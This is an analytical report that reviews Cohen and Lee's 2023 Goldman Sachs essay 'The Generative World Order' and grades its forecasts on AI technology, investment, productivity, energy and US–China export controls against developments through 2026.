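# "The Generative World Order": Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of AI geopolitics and how it has held up

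## What is "The Generative World Order", and what does it forecast?

*The generative world order* (2023), by Jared Cohen and George Lee, is an essay on how generative AI may change the balance of power among nations. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content. The main kind, the large language model (LLM), learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The investment bank Goldman Sachs published the essay through its Global Institute on 14 December 2023, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT. Cohen and Lee co-head the institute, and Lucas Greenbaum, Frank Long and Wilson Shirley contributed to the essay. Cohen and Lee argue that the United States leads China in generative AI "for now", that a group of countries below great-power rank will help shape the technology, and that choices about it will stay easy to change for only a few years.

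Goldman had launched the institute seven weeks earlier, on 26 October 2023, to offer clients insights on geopolitics and technology, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs forays into geopolitical advisory business* (2023). In the Financial Times' *Goldman Sachs enters geopolitical advice business*, Cohen said he wanted "commercial insights for our clients", not "another think-tank". Clients pay nothing extra for access. Cohen had joined the bank from Google's parent company, where he ran a research unit called Jigsaw, and had earlier worked on policy planning at the US State Department.

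The intended readers have investments and supply chains at stake, which may help explain why the essay sets out options and gives hardly any probabilities. Goldman closes it with a disclaimer that the text "is not a product of Goldman Sachs Global Investment Research", that its views may differ from those of other departments, and that the bank has no duty to update it. But Cohen and Lee take their headline economic estimate from the bank's researchers, who reckoned in their baseline case that widespread adoption of AI could add 1.5% to annual productivity growth over ten years and lift global GDP by nearly $7 trillion. The bank's economists are therefore primarily responsible for that estimate, and Cohen and Lee for the geopolitical argument.

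### Swing states, before and after AI

The idea of global swing states, which is central to that argument, predates the essay. Kliman and Fontaine (2012), in *Global Swing States*, used the term for Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey, four rising democracies they wanted Washington to build closer partnerships with. Cohen's version is broader and more commercial. He first outlined it in a podcast recorded in March 2023, Goldman Sachs' *Navigating the new geopolitical and technology landscape* (2023), in which Lee concluded that companies would need to know where to commit resources, country by country.

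Two months later, Cohen set out the idea in full in *The rise of geopolitical swing states*. A geopolitical swing state is a relatively stable country with a global agenda independent of Washington and Beijing, and with the will and the means to pursue it. Like swing states in American elections, which either party can win, these countries can side with either power, depending on the issue. Cohen calls this strategy multi-alignment. Multi-aligned countries work with both powers, whereas non-aligned countries in the Cold War tried to stay out of both camps. His prime example is India, which deepened its defence and technology ties with the United States while buying discounted Russian oil. The strategy works only if the US and China compete hard enough to need other countries but stop short of a war that would force everyone to choose sides.

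Cohen sorts swing states into four overlapping categories. Some hold an advantage in a critical part of a supply chain, as Taiwan does in chips and Chile in lithium. Others, such as Mexico and Vietnam, are well placed to receive factories that companies move closer to home or to friendlier countries. A third group, which includes the Gulf states, Norway and Singapore, has unusually large amounts of capital and is willing to invest it abroad. The last category covers developed economies, such as France, Germany and South Korea, whose leaders pursue a global vision within certain constraints. The criteria are broad, and Cohen names more than twenty countries as examples.

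For AI, Cohen and Lee replace the categories with four capabilities, of which a country needs at least one:

1. economic or regulatory power to shape innovation and its commercial use worldwide;
2. a distinctive base of AI technology and talent;
3. world-leading companies that control chokepoints, meaning stages of the supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can block others;
4. a clear national AI strategy, with the will and ability to carry it out and to deploy capital.

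Attractiveness to relocating factories drops out of the criteria, and Mexico drops out with it. Talent comes in. The eight countries in the essay's summary owe their places to rather different things:

| Country | What it brings, in the essay's account |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Third in private AI investment, behind the US and China; home of DeepMind; host of the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 |
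| United Arab Emirates | A minister for AI since 2017; capital to buy advanced chips; its own Arabic-language models; ties to both Washington and Beijing |
| Israel | $3.2 billion of private AI investment in 2022, fourth in the world; strength in cyber security and defence |
| Japan and South Korea | Major companies in chip design, chip manufacturing and chipmaking equipment |
| Taiwan | 90% of the leading-edge chips that advanced AI needs, mostly the work of one company, TSMC |
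| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits |
| India | The largest population; cheap digital systems at national scale; a share of AI publications that rose from 1.3% in 2010 to 5.6% in 2021 |

Cohen gave a different list when he spoke about swing states in general. In Goldman Sachs' *Uncharted territory* (2023), a podcast recorded on the day the essay came out, he named eleven: Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the UAE, India, South Korea, Brazil, Norway, Japan, Australia, France and Germany. Only four of them are among the AI eight. Whether "swing states" gained influence therefore depends on which list is used, and for AI it has to be the list of eight.

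Several of the eight also do not shift much between the great powers. Cohen and Lee describe Japan and the Netherlands as partners in the American export controls on chips (government limits on what companies may sell abroad), so both had already picked a side on the question that mattered most in 2023. The UAE and India fit the original definition of "swing state" far better. For the others, the term seems to mean little more than a country that has something the great powers need.

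The body of the essay covers more ground than the summary. Cohen and Lee begin their country sketches with the European Union, citing its 450 million inhabitants and its AI Act, a general law on AI whose terms EU negotiators had agreed days earlier. The EU has the clearest regulatory power of any player in the essay, yet it is not among the eight. Cohen and Lee rate it a leader in regulation and a laggard in innovation. Within the EU they single out France, which was betting on firms that publish their models openly. As more distant prospects they name Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Norway, rich countries with "many of the assets that could make them powerful AI players". They also develop only slightly a term introduced in the summary, "innovation blocs", meaning AI partnerships that swing states may form among themselves or with a great power.

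### The argument

"The Generative World Order" begins with Cohen and Lee's claim that ChatGPT reached leaders in every capital and commercial centre at once. Earlier technologies, from the printing press to the internet, reached some countries long before others. Cohen and Lee concede that "this simultaneity does not imply parity", since countries differ in talent, money and appetite for risk. But all of them face the same period of maximum flexibility, which they call the inter-AI years and expect to last "a few years at most".

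Developers then build particular norms and values into the technology, governments settle on their strategies and form blocs with like-minded countries, and changing course becomes harder. The "generative world order" of the title is whatever arrangement has taken shape by then.

This is the most distinctive forecast in the essay and also one of the least specific. Cohen and Lee do not explain how anyone could tell a closed window from an open one. If "a few years" means three, the window closes around December 2026. But they also remark that the Reformation did not immediately follow the printing press and that few people foresaw the effects of social media, which are reasons to expect a long and confused period of adjustment rather than a window that closes within a few years.

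Cohen and Lee see two superpowers in this window, and everyone else. The American lead rests on universities, companies and access to the best chips. Chinese developers face an "uphill battle" in training LLMs because the export controls of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict the chips they can buy, and their own government's censorship rules limit the data they can use and the answers their models may give. Cohen and Lee think this disadvantage may not last, since Huawei had just shipped a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor despite the controls. They expect politics to steer economics on both sides, through tariffs, sanctions, industrial policy, investment screening and export controls. The swing states matter because both superpowers depend on them, especially on Taiwan's factories. Cohen and Lee think comprehensive global governance of AI is unrealistic in the short term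 and expect more from like-minded groups such as the G7.

### Scale up or scale down

Much of this depends on whether AI follows a scale-up or a scale-down path, a technical question that Cohen and Lee leave open. On the scale-up path, ever-larger general-purpose models handle most uses, and they cost so much to build that only a few firms can compete, as in chip manufacturing. On the scale-down path, smaller models tuned for particular tasks are good enough, and many firms and countries can build them.

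"The Generative World Order" treats scale-up as the "default assumption" because larger models had consistently performed better for a decade, but it also raises four considerations against scale-up. Small models already sufficed for many jobs in 2023, and they are easier to adjust. Larger models might run into diminishing returns, as the AI researcher Yann LeCun expected of systems that only predict the next word. And developers had already used most of the open web as training data.

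The geopolitical consequences depend on the hardware each approach requires. Scale-up requires enormous data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most models. Governments therefore have only a small number of firms to supervise, and chip-producing countries can gain leverage by restricting supply. If scale-down prevails, older chips will be good enough for many purposes, export controls will be less effective, and power will spread to more actors, including dangerous ones.

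A shift in spending from training to inference could lead to the same result, whatever the size of models. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Cohen and Lee compare training to capital expenditure and inference to the cost of goods sold. Inference can run on less advanced hardware, so if most spending moves there, a country cut off from the best chips loses less. Even so, they conclude that the importance of export controls "will increase" as AI comes to need more computing power. This is their answer for the case where models keep getting larger, but here they state it without that condition.

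Cohen and Lee's two paths also pair scale-up with closed models and scale-down with open ones, but size and openness are separate choices. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that others can download, run and adapt it. Nothing in the technology prevents a developer from publishing a very large one. The essay has no scenario for models that are both huge and open, so its forecasts about size and openness need to be judged separately.

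### What can be checked

An essay that presents two opposite scenarios will contain a passage that fits almost any outcome, so judging its accuracy requires checking how firmly it makes each claim.

Some of the forecasts are firm. "We expect generative AI models to become increasingly multimodal," Cohen and Lee write, meaning that one model will handle text, images, audio and video together. Others are conditional: "Assuming widespread adoption, we expect a pivot, with inference becoming the lion's share" of spending on AI workloads. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) count conditional forecasts as valid but narrower predictions, because they constrain what we should expect once the condition holds.

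Much of the rest consists of possibilities, such as "these players may form innovation blocs". Gardner (2015) argues in *Superforecasting*, written with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that a forecaster who uses "could", "might" or "may" can be "saying almost anything". That is a little too strict here. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting the most reasonable falsifiable version of a loose claim, without strengthening or weakening it to suit one's view of the writer. For the blocs, a fair version that events could contradict would be that some swing states enter substantial AI partnerships, with each other or with a great power, within a few years.

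Some of the firmly worded forecasts are also hard to check. The forecast that swing states "will have a meaningful role" is as confident as the one about multimodal models, but much harder to get wrong. The same is true of the forecast that by the end of 2024 "we will have a better idea" of how AI will transform labour and the balance of power. "The Generative World Order" gives few dates, and several of them come from other people's forecasts, such as the Goldman researchers' figure of more than $160 billion in private AI investment by 2025.

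Five verdicts cover the possible results as of December 2026:

- *Borne out*: events match the plain meaning of the statement.
- *Partly borne out*: the direction was right, but the size, the timing or the actor was wrong.
- *Not borne out*: events went the other way, or something due by now has not happened.
- *Unresolved*: it is too early to say, as with a ten-year estimate of productivity, or the condition attached to the forecast has not yet been met.
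- *Untestable*: the statement is too vague for any outcome to count against it.

The middle grade deserves scrutiny because a lenient judge can use it to avoid marking a forecast wrong. It is borrowed from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts and warns readers to be suspicious of the partials. The review's record is also a rough benchmark. Seven of its ten graded forecasts about the AI industry from the 2018 to 2024 editions were full hits, compared with one of four about geopolitics. Four is a tiny sample, but Cohen and Lee were working mostly in geopolitics, the harder field.

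The verdicts also don't measure how difficult each prediction was. Volunteers who graded the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were told to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as true. Multimodal models were already on the market when Cohen and Lee predicted more of them, so a correct prediction there deserves much less credit than a correct prediction of how long the American lead over China would last.

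## Did AI technology and its economic effects develop as the essay expected?

Cohen and Lee were right about most of what generative AI would be able to do by 2026. They were less accurate about the hardware it would run on, and the investment figure they took from Goldman's researchers was far too low. Their largest economic claim is about productivity, and the period it covers won't end for years.

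### Multimodal, cheaper and more independent

Multimodality was the safest of the essay's technical forecasts, and it has been borne out. Eight days before the essay came out, Google had announced Gemini, a model trained on text, images, audio and video together, and by May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o took all four as input. The quality of generated images has also risen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in its *Data Insights* series that US adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, barely better than chance.

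Cohen and Lee expected more "value engineering", their term for work that makes models cheaper to run, such as distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Prices have since fallen steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

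Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmark prices are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work, and some of the fall in prices may reflect investors' willingness to cover losses. Even after a large correction for these problems, the forecast of falling costs would still be right. Cohen and Lee also expected the technology to become "more sustainable", but this is doubtful because use has grown so much faster than efficiency that total power demand is rising steeply.

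Agents were harder to predict. Cohen and Lee expected persistent memory to "enable better long-range planning and true agentic scenarios", and raised the possibility of always-on personal assistants that can carry out instructions. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that duration. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

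That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the measure applies to tasks whose results can be checked. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

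Consumer products have still arrived. OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Fortune reported that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA. Setting up an agent doesn't mean relying on it, but these products are recognisably the assistants that Cohen and Lee described.

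The forecast has proved correct, and it deserves more credit than the one about multimodality, though its explanation was incomplete. Memory helped, but much of the progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward the attempts that succeed. This method works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, which probably explains why agents are so much weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

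### Bigger models, and more of the small ones

The essay's "default assumption" of scale-up has held, as measured by computing power. This is the best available measure of scale because most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate, which covers running models as well as training them.

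What became of the four reasons for doubt?

The argument that small models would be good enough was half right. The fall in prices shows that they became good enough for a great many jobs, but customers moved on to harder jobs and paid for larger models to do them. Cohen and Lee also thought that specialised models might win because developers can adjust them more easily, so that "there's an app for that" would become "there's a model for that". In biology, specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are well established. Yet Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints now acknowledge the use of LLMs, nearly as many as acknowledge the specialised tools. Many of those uses are writing and literature review, so general models are mostly used alongside AlphaFold rather than in place of it.

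The predicted plateau has not appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Yann LeCun's doubts about systems that only predict the next word remain untested, because developers added reinforcement learning and long stretches of reasoning before each answer. These additions also eased the shortage of training data. Cohen and Lee thought the open web might run out within "the next generation or two" of models, but a model that practises on checkable problems produces much of its own training material.

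Scaling up has not confined the technology to a few companies, however. Only a few can afford to build the best models, and their share of the world's computing power is growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the global stock tripled. But the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lag in cyber security was six to seven months in October. In one controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

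Cohen and Lee expected wide access to AI, and the dangers that go with it, if small models prevailed. Wide access came with large models instead, partly because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek chose to publish theirs. The default assumption has held up, but the market structure they derived from it has only partly emerged.

### Inference took over, but not on older chips

Cohen and Lee expected inference to overtake training and to run on less advanced chips, since it is "far less computationally intensive". Both claims seemed reasonable in 2023, when inference mostly meant a chatbot writing a few paragraphs.

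A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter that the model uses, so longer answers take more computation. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of intermediate work before it replies. An agent does this at every step as it reads files, runs programs and adds the results to its history, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A job that takes 300,000 tokens needs about a thousand times as much computation as a 300-token reply from the same model, and more when processing the long history is included.

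That history also takes up memory. To avoid reprocessing everything at each step, the system stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reads them back whenever it writes a new one. The chips therefore need a lot of fast memory and fast links to one another, in addition to raw arithmetic speed. NVIDIA (2026) makes the same point about growing histories in a post promoting its newest hardware. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but independent analysts agree.

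The shift towards inference is plain enough. Long agentic jobs now dominate the traffic of commercial inference, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, a benchmark from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and in April 2026 business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT. Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. (Cohen and Lee had expected the shortage of advanced chips to last until production caught up, and it has lasted.)

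It is less certain that inference has the "lion's share" of spending, since these figures measure traffic and demand, not costs. Even full accounts might not settle the question, because reinforcement learning trains a model by having it generate enormous numbers of trial answers, which is also inference. The essay was right about the direction of spending, but the size of the shift is unproven.

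The claim about older chips has fared worse. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined data on chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents. Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the index accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, largely because the newest chips are much better at this kind of work. If older chips had been nearly as suitable, the two growth rates would have been close.

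Older hardware can still run a model, slowly or at greater cost, as it could in 2023, and Cohen and Lee did say that advanced hardware would be faster. Their forecast was interesting because it implied that the best chips would matter less as inference grew, which would have consequences for export controls, but that implication has not been borne out.

They also thought the shift might help Nvidia's competitors, because its software advantage matters less in inference. Epoch AI's figures give this some support. Shipments of Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom helps produce, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Google also uses TPUs for training, so inference can't explain all of that growth.

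### Energy

Between 2010 and 2018, the computing output of the world's data centres grew sixfold while their energy use rose by only 6%. Cohen and Lee expected this trend to end because GPUs use so much power, and they expected the cost and availability of electricity to become a "key factor" in where companies build. They thought this would benefit places with plenty of energy, even remote ones.

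Goldman's bankers now call power "probably the forever bottleneck". Mills (2026) summarises their report for Axios in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*. The bankers expect data centres' power demand to rise by 170% between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60% of the growth in the United States. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed American power and storage projects are waiting for a grid connection, more than twice the capacity already installed, though many will never be built. The median project takes roughly five years from application to operation, long enough for an AI company to design and release several generations of models.

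These delays show that power limits how fast the industry can build, but they are weaker evidence about where it builds. Bogaart and colleagues report that some 72% of the computing power installed since 2022 has gone to the United States, so five-year queues have not driven the industry abroad, even if cheap energy is part of the Gulf states' appeal. Within the United States, local opposition has become a constraint that Cohen and Lee did not mention. Mills links it directly to 76 of the 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. A region with abundant energy may therefore lose projects to one with less energy but less opposition. The forecast is partly borne out, because power is a constraint as Cohen and Lee expected, but the industry's location follows energy less closely than they predicted.

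### Investment

The essay's figure of more than $160 billion in private AI investment by 2025 probably comes from a 2023 estimate by Goldman's economists. They expected private investment to rise from $91.9 billion in 2022 to $158.4 billion in 2025, according to Starkville Daily News' *Global investment in AI could near $200 billion by 2025*. The 2022 figure matches the one in Stanford University's AI Index, which counts money that investors put into private AI companies. The index leaves out most of what large technology companies spend on their own data centres, where the boom took place.

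The numbers in circulation measure quite different things:

| Measure | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | Investors' money going into AI companies | $158.4 billion in 2025 (forecast made in 2023) |
| Hyperscaler capital spending | Everything the largest US cloud companies build or buy, for AI or not, anywhere in the world | $794 billion in 2026 (analysts' consensus) |
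| Global AI investment | Spending above 2022 levels by a wider set of companies, including private and foreign ones | About $1 trillion in 2026, of which $581 billion in the US |

The last two rows come from Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026), which also forecasts that the total since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. Subtracting the 2026 forecast leaves about $800 billion for 2023 to 2025. If spending rose every year, 2025 accounted for more than a third of that, or upwards of $270 billion. Epoch AI measured hyperscalers' capital spending at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, close to the essay's figure for the whole year.

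The forecast of "more than $160 billion" is partly borne out, since it was literally correct but much too low as an estimate of the scale of the boom. Goldman's longer-range guess from 2023 looks better. Darasha reported at the time for the business news site Zawya that the bank thought AI investment could eventually peak at 2.5% to 4% of American GDP. Goldman Sachs now puts AI investment at 1.8% of GDP in 2026 and expects 2.8% in 2028.

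### Productivity

A month before the essay, Joseph Briggs, one of the Goldman economists who forecast 1.5 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth, presented the basis for that forecast in his slides *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*. Briggs (2023) estimated that AI could automate about a quarter of current work tasks in the United States and other developed economies. Output per worker would then rise in three ways: people who keep their jobs get more done, companies need fewer workers for the same output, and the workers they let go find other productive work.

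The baseline assumes that companies adopt AI over ten years. If adoption takes 20 years, the annual boost falls to 0.7 points, and if it takes 30, to 0.5. The total gain stays nearly the same, at about 15%, but is spread over a longer period. The forecast therefore depends on two guesses: how much AI can eventually do and how quickly companies will adopt it. The first matters even more, because the boost is 0.3 points if AI is much less powerful than the baseline assumes and 2.9 if it is much more powerful. Given that range, the essay's single figure of 1.5 makes the forecast look more certain than the research behind it does.

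Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Productivity growth averaged about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The full AI effect that Goldman forecast would raise that to around 3%, so it has clearly not arrived.

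The predicted effect wasn't due yet, however, because the forecast's ten-year period begins with widespread adoption. When Goldman Sachs revisited the forecast a year later, Briggs expected a measurable effect on American GDP only from 2027. Annual productivity figures also vary by a percentage point or more for reasons unrelated to AI, and statisticians revise them for years.

The investment boom is not early proof of the productivity forecast either, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone later works more productively. It also raises GDP by less than the headline sums suggest, since the US imports most of the equipment. Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 points to American growth in 2027, or only 0.2 excluding semiconductors, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The productivity forecast is unresolved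 and will probably remain so into the 2030s.

### The 2024 elections

One of Cohen and Lee's predictions could be checked much sooner. They wrote that, with 41% of the world's population due to vote in 2024, people would better understand by the end of that year how AI was "both strengthening and undermining democratic societies".

Researchers found that AI had undermined elections less than many had feared. Stockwell and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute in London, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election. They cautioned that there was little data on how such disinformation affects voters, and they thought it had inflamed political debate and amplified other falsehoods. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*, examined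 cases collected by the magazine WIRED from elections around the world. They saw no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI.

Neither study found an effect, but neither could observe whether private messages or conversations with chatbots changed people's votes, so they don't rule one out. Cohen and Lee predicted only that people would understand AI's effect on elections better by the end of 2024, and they did. The forecast was correct, but it would also have been correct if deepfakes had changed the results.

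## Has the US–China rivalry gone as the essay expected?

Cohen and Lee were right that the United States would keep its lead in generative AI, but only partly right about what would hold China back. They named three handicaps: a shortage of advanced chips, censorship, and Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies. By late 2026 the chip shortage was clearly hurting Chinese developers, but there was little sign that censorship or the crackdown had slowed them much.

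In December 2023, Cohen and Lee thought China equaled the US in many older fields of AI research but was well behind in generative AI, where "the overwhelming majority of innovations" were American. They put Chinese chipmaking two generations behind the best. Joint research between the two countries had quadrupled from 2010 to 2021 and then slowed, and they thought it would probably keep slowing. They wrote that China faced an "uphill battle" in training LLMs "for now" but gave no date, so the useful test is how large the gap became and why.

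### DeepSeek

The American lead suddenly looked fragile in January 2025. On the 20th, DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up backed by a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on tests of mathematics and coding. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier and kept its weights private. DeepSeek published R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

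The reported cost caused more alarm than the scores. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, a model it had released in December. The company said V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excluded staff, earlier research and failed experiments, but many people read it as the full cost of building a rival to OpenAI.

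Much of the saving came from the design of V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It therefore needed roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model the same size that used them all. DeepSeek then taught R1 to reason, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value. Investors sold because they feared that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed, but it went on to need far more.

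The DeepSeek episode was weaker evidence about export controls than it seemed at the time. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a good American chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 controls and sold under them. Those controls were too loose, and Washington took a year to close the gap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

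### How far behind?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The model ran on Huawei's processors, according to the newsletter Memorandum. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*.

In July, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". A week later, on 16 July, the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, as Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune. Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder. That was still an impressive result for a company of about 300 people.

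American labs have since released stronger models, and they keep others in-house. The US therefore leads by a matter of months, although the best open-weight models are Chinese. The forecast that the US would keep its lead has held up. The "uphill battle" forecast was partly right, because Chinese labs did face real difficulty but got much further than the phrase suggested.

The gap is surprisingly short given how unevenly computing power is spread. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) writes that 72% of new computing capacity went to the US and 10% to China, according to Newsroom America's summary, *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). If Chinese labs could use only a seventh as much computing power per training run as American labs, and nothing else mattered, they would be more than a year behind. Frontier training runs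 have grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate sevenfold growth takes about 14 months (ln 7 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years).

This is a crude calculation, since national totals include the chips that serve users, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the labs that are behind. But it suggests that Chinese labs are making up for their shortage of hardware. They do this partly through efficient design. The rest seems to come from computing power that the national totals miss, such as chips rented abroad, and from distilling more capable American models.

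Cohen and Lee did not foresee that China would lead in open-weight models. Their examples of open models were Meta's Llama 2 and the UAE's Falcon, and they described France's government as the one betting on openness. Chip shortages may have contributed to China's lead. An expert interviewed by Scientific American argued that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still gain influence by publishing its model's weights, because other firms can then host the model. The expert thought that export controls, which were meant to contain Chinese AI, had made publishing the weights more attractive, but did not think they fully explained the choice.

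### Censorship and the technology crackdown

Cohen and Lee argued that, besides limiting the training data, censorship would give Chinese developers a harder engineering problem, because nobody can predict everything a language model will write. They quoted April 2023 draft rules requiring generated content to "embody the Core Socialist Values", but acknowledged that Beijing had since softened the rules.

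Chinese chatbots are censored. DeepSeek's, for example, refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. But censorship reduced the models' capabilities only slightly, probably because the most valuable progress came in mathematics, coding and agentic work, where political content hardly matters. Developers can also add refusals late in training, after a model has learned most of what it knows. The final rules also exempted models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, which left researchers a good deal of freedom.

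The forecast that censorship would make Chinese models less capable has not been borne out, although nobody can observe how good they would have been without it. Chinese labs complain about limited computing power "all the time", according to Scientific American's expert, and recent reports attribute model delays to chip problems and blocked distillation. Censorship may still matter commercially, since a foreign government or newspaper has reason to distrust a model that avoids certain subjects.

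Cohen and Lee expected the uncertainty caused by Beijing's crackdown on technology companies to make private firms less dynamic. This was a reasonable worry in 2023, because Beijing had stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, in 2020. Yet private start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI produced China's leading open-weight models. In February 2025, Xi Jinping held a public meeting with technology founders, including Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Cohen and Lee treated the crackdown as a lasting feature of the Chinese system, but Beijing could relax it once AI became a priority.

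### Controls as bargaining chips

"Overall, semiconductor export controls' importance will increase," Cohen and Lee wrote. They imagined a coalition steadily tightening its control over a chokepoint, but the actual path was much more erratic.

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious export controls so far. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models. It would also have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

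Nvidia's sales to China followed a similar zigzag. In April 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would allow the sales again. It then went further and opened the way for a much better chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence to sell H200s in China. Officials now judge applications case by case, subject to several conditions:

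- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' facilities abroad, so a Chinese firm could in principle get H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Singapore.

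China's controls on minerals have mattered more than Cohen and Lee suggested. They mentioned Beijing's restrictions on gallium, germanium and graphite in a single sentence, as a response to American pressure. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many other components. In October it announced wider rules that would have covered some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce in which Washington also made concessions.

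Cohen and Lee's general forecast that geopolitics would increasingly drive economic decisions was correct, but economic pressure also shaped geopolitics. Once Beijing could threaten to cut off essential materials, chip controls that Washington had justified on national security grounds became negotiable. Cohen and Lee described both sides' controls in 2023 but didn't consider that they might offset each other.

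### Renting chips instead of buying them

The essay's remark about cloud computing has held up well. Cohen and Lee thought Washington might introduce "cloud computing end-use rules", which congressional committees had proposed. Without such rules, a Chinese company that can't import a chip can still rent time on one in another country.

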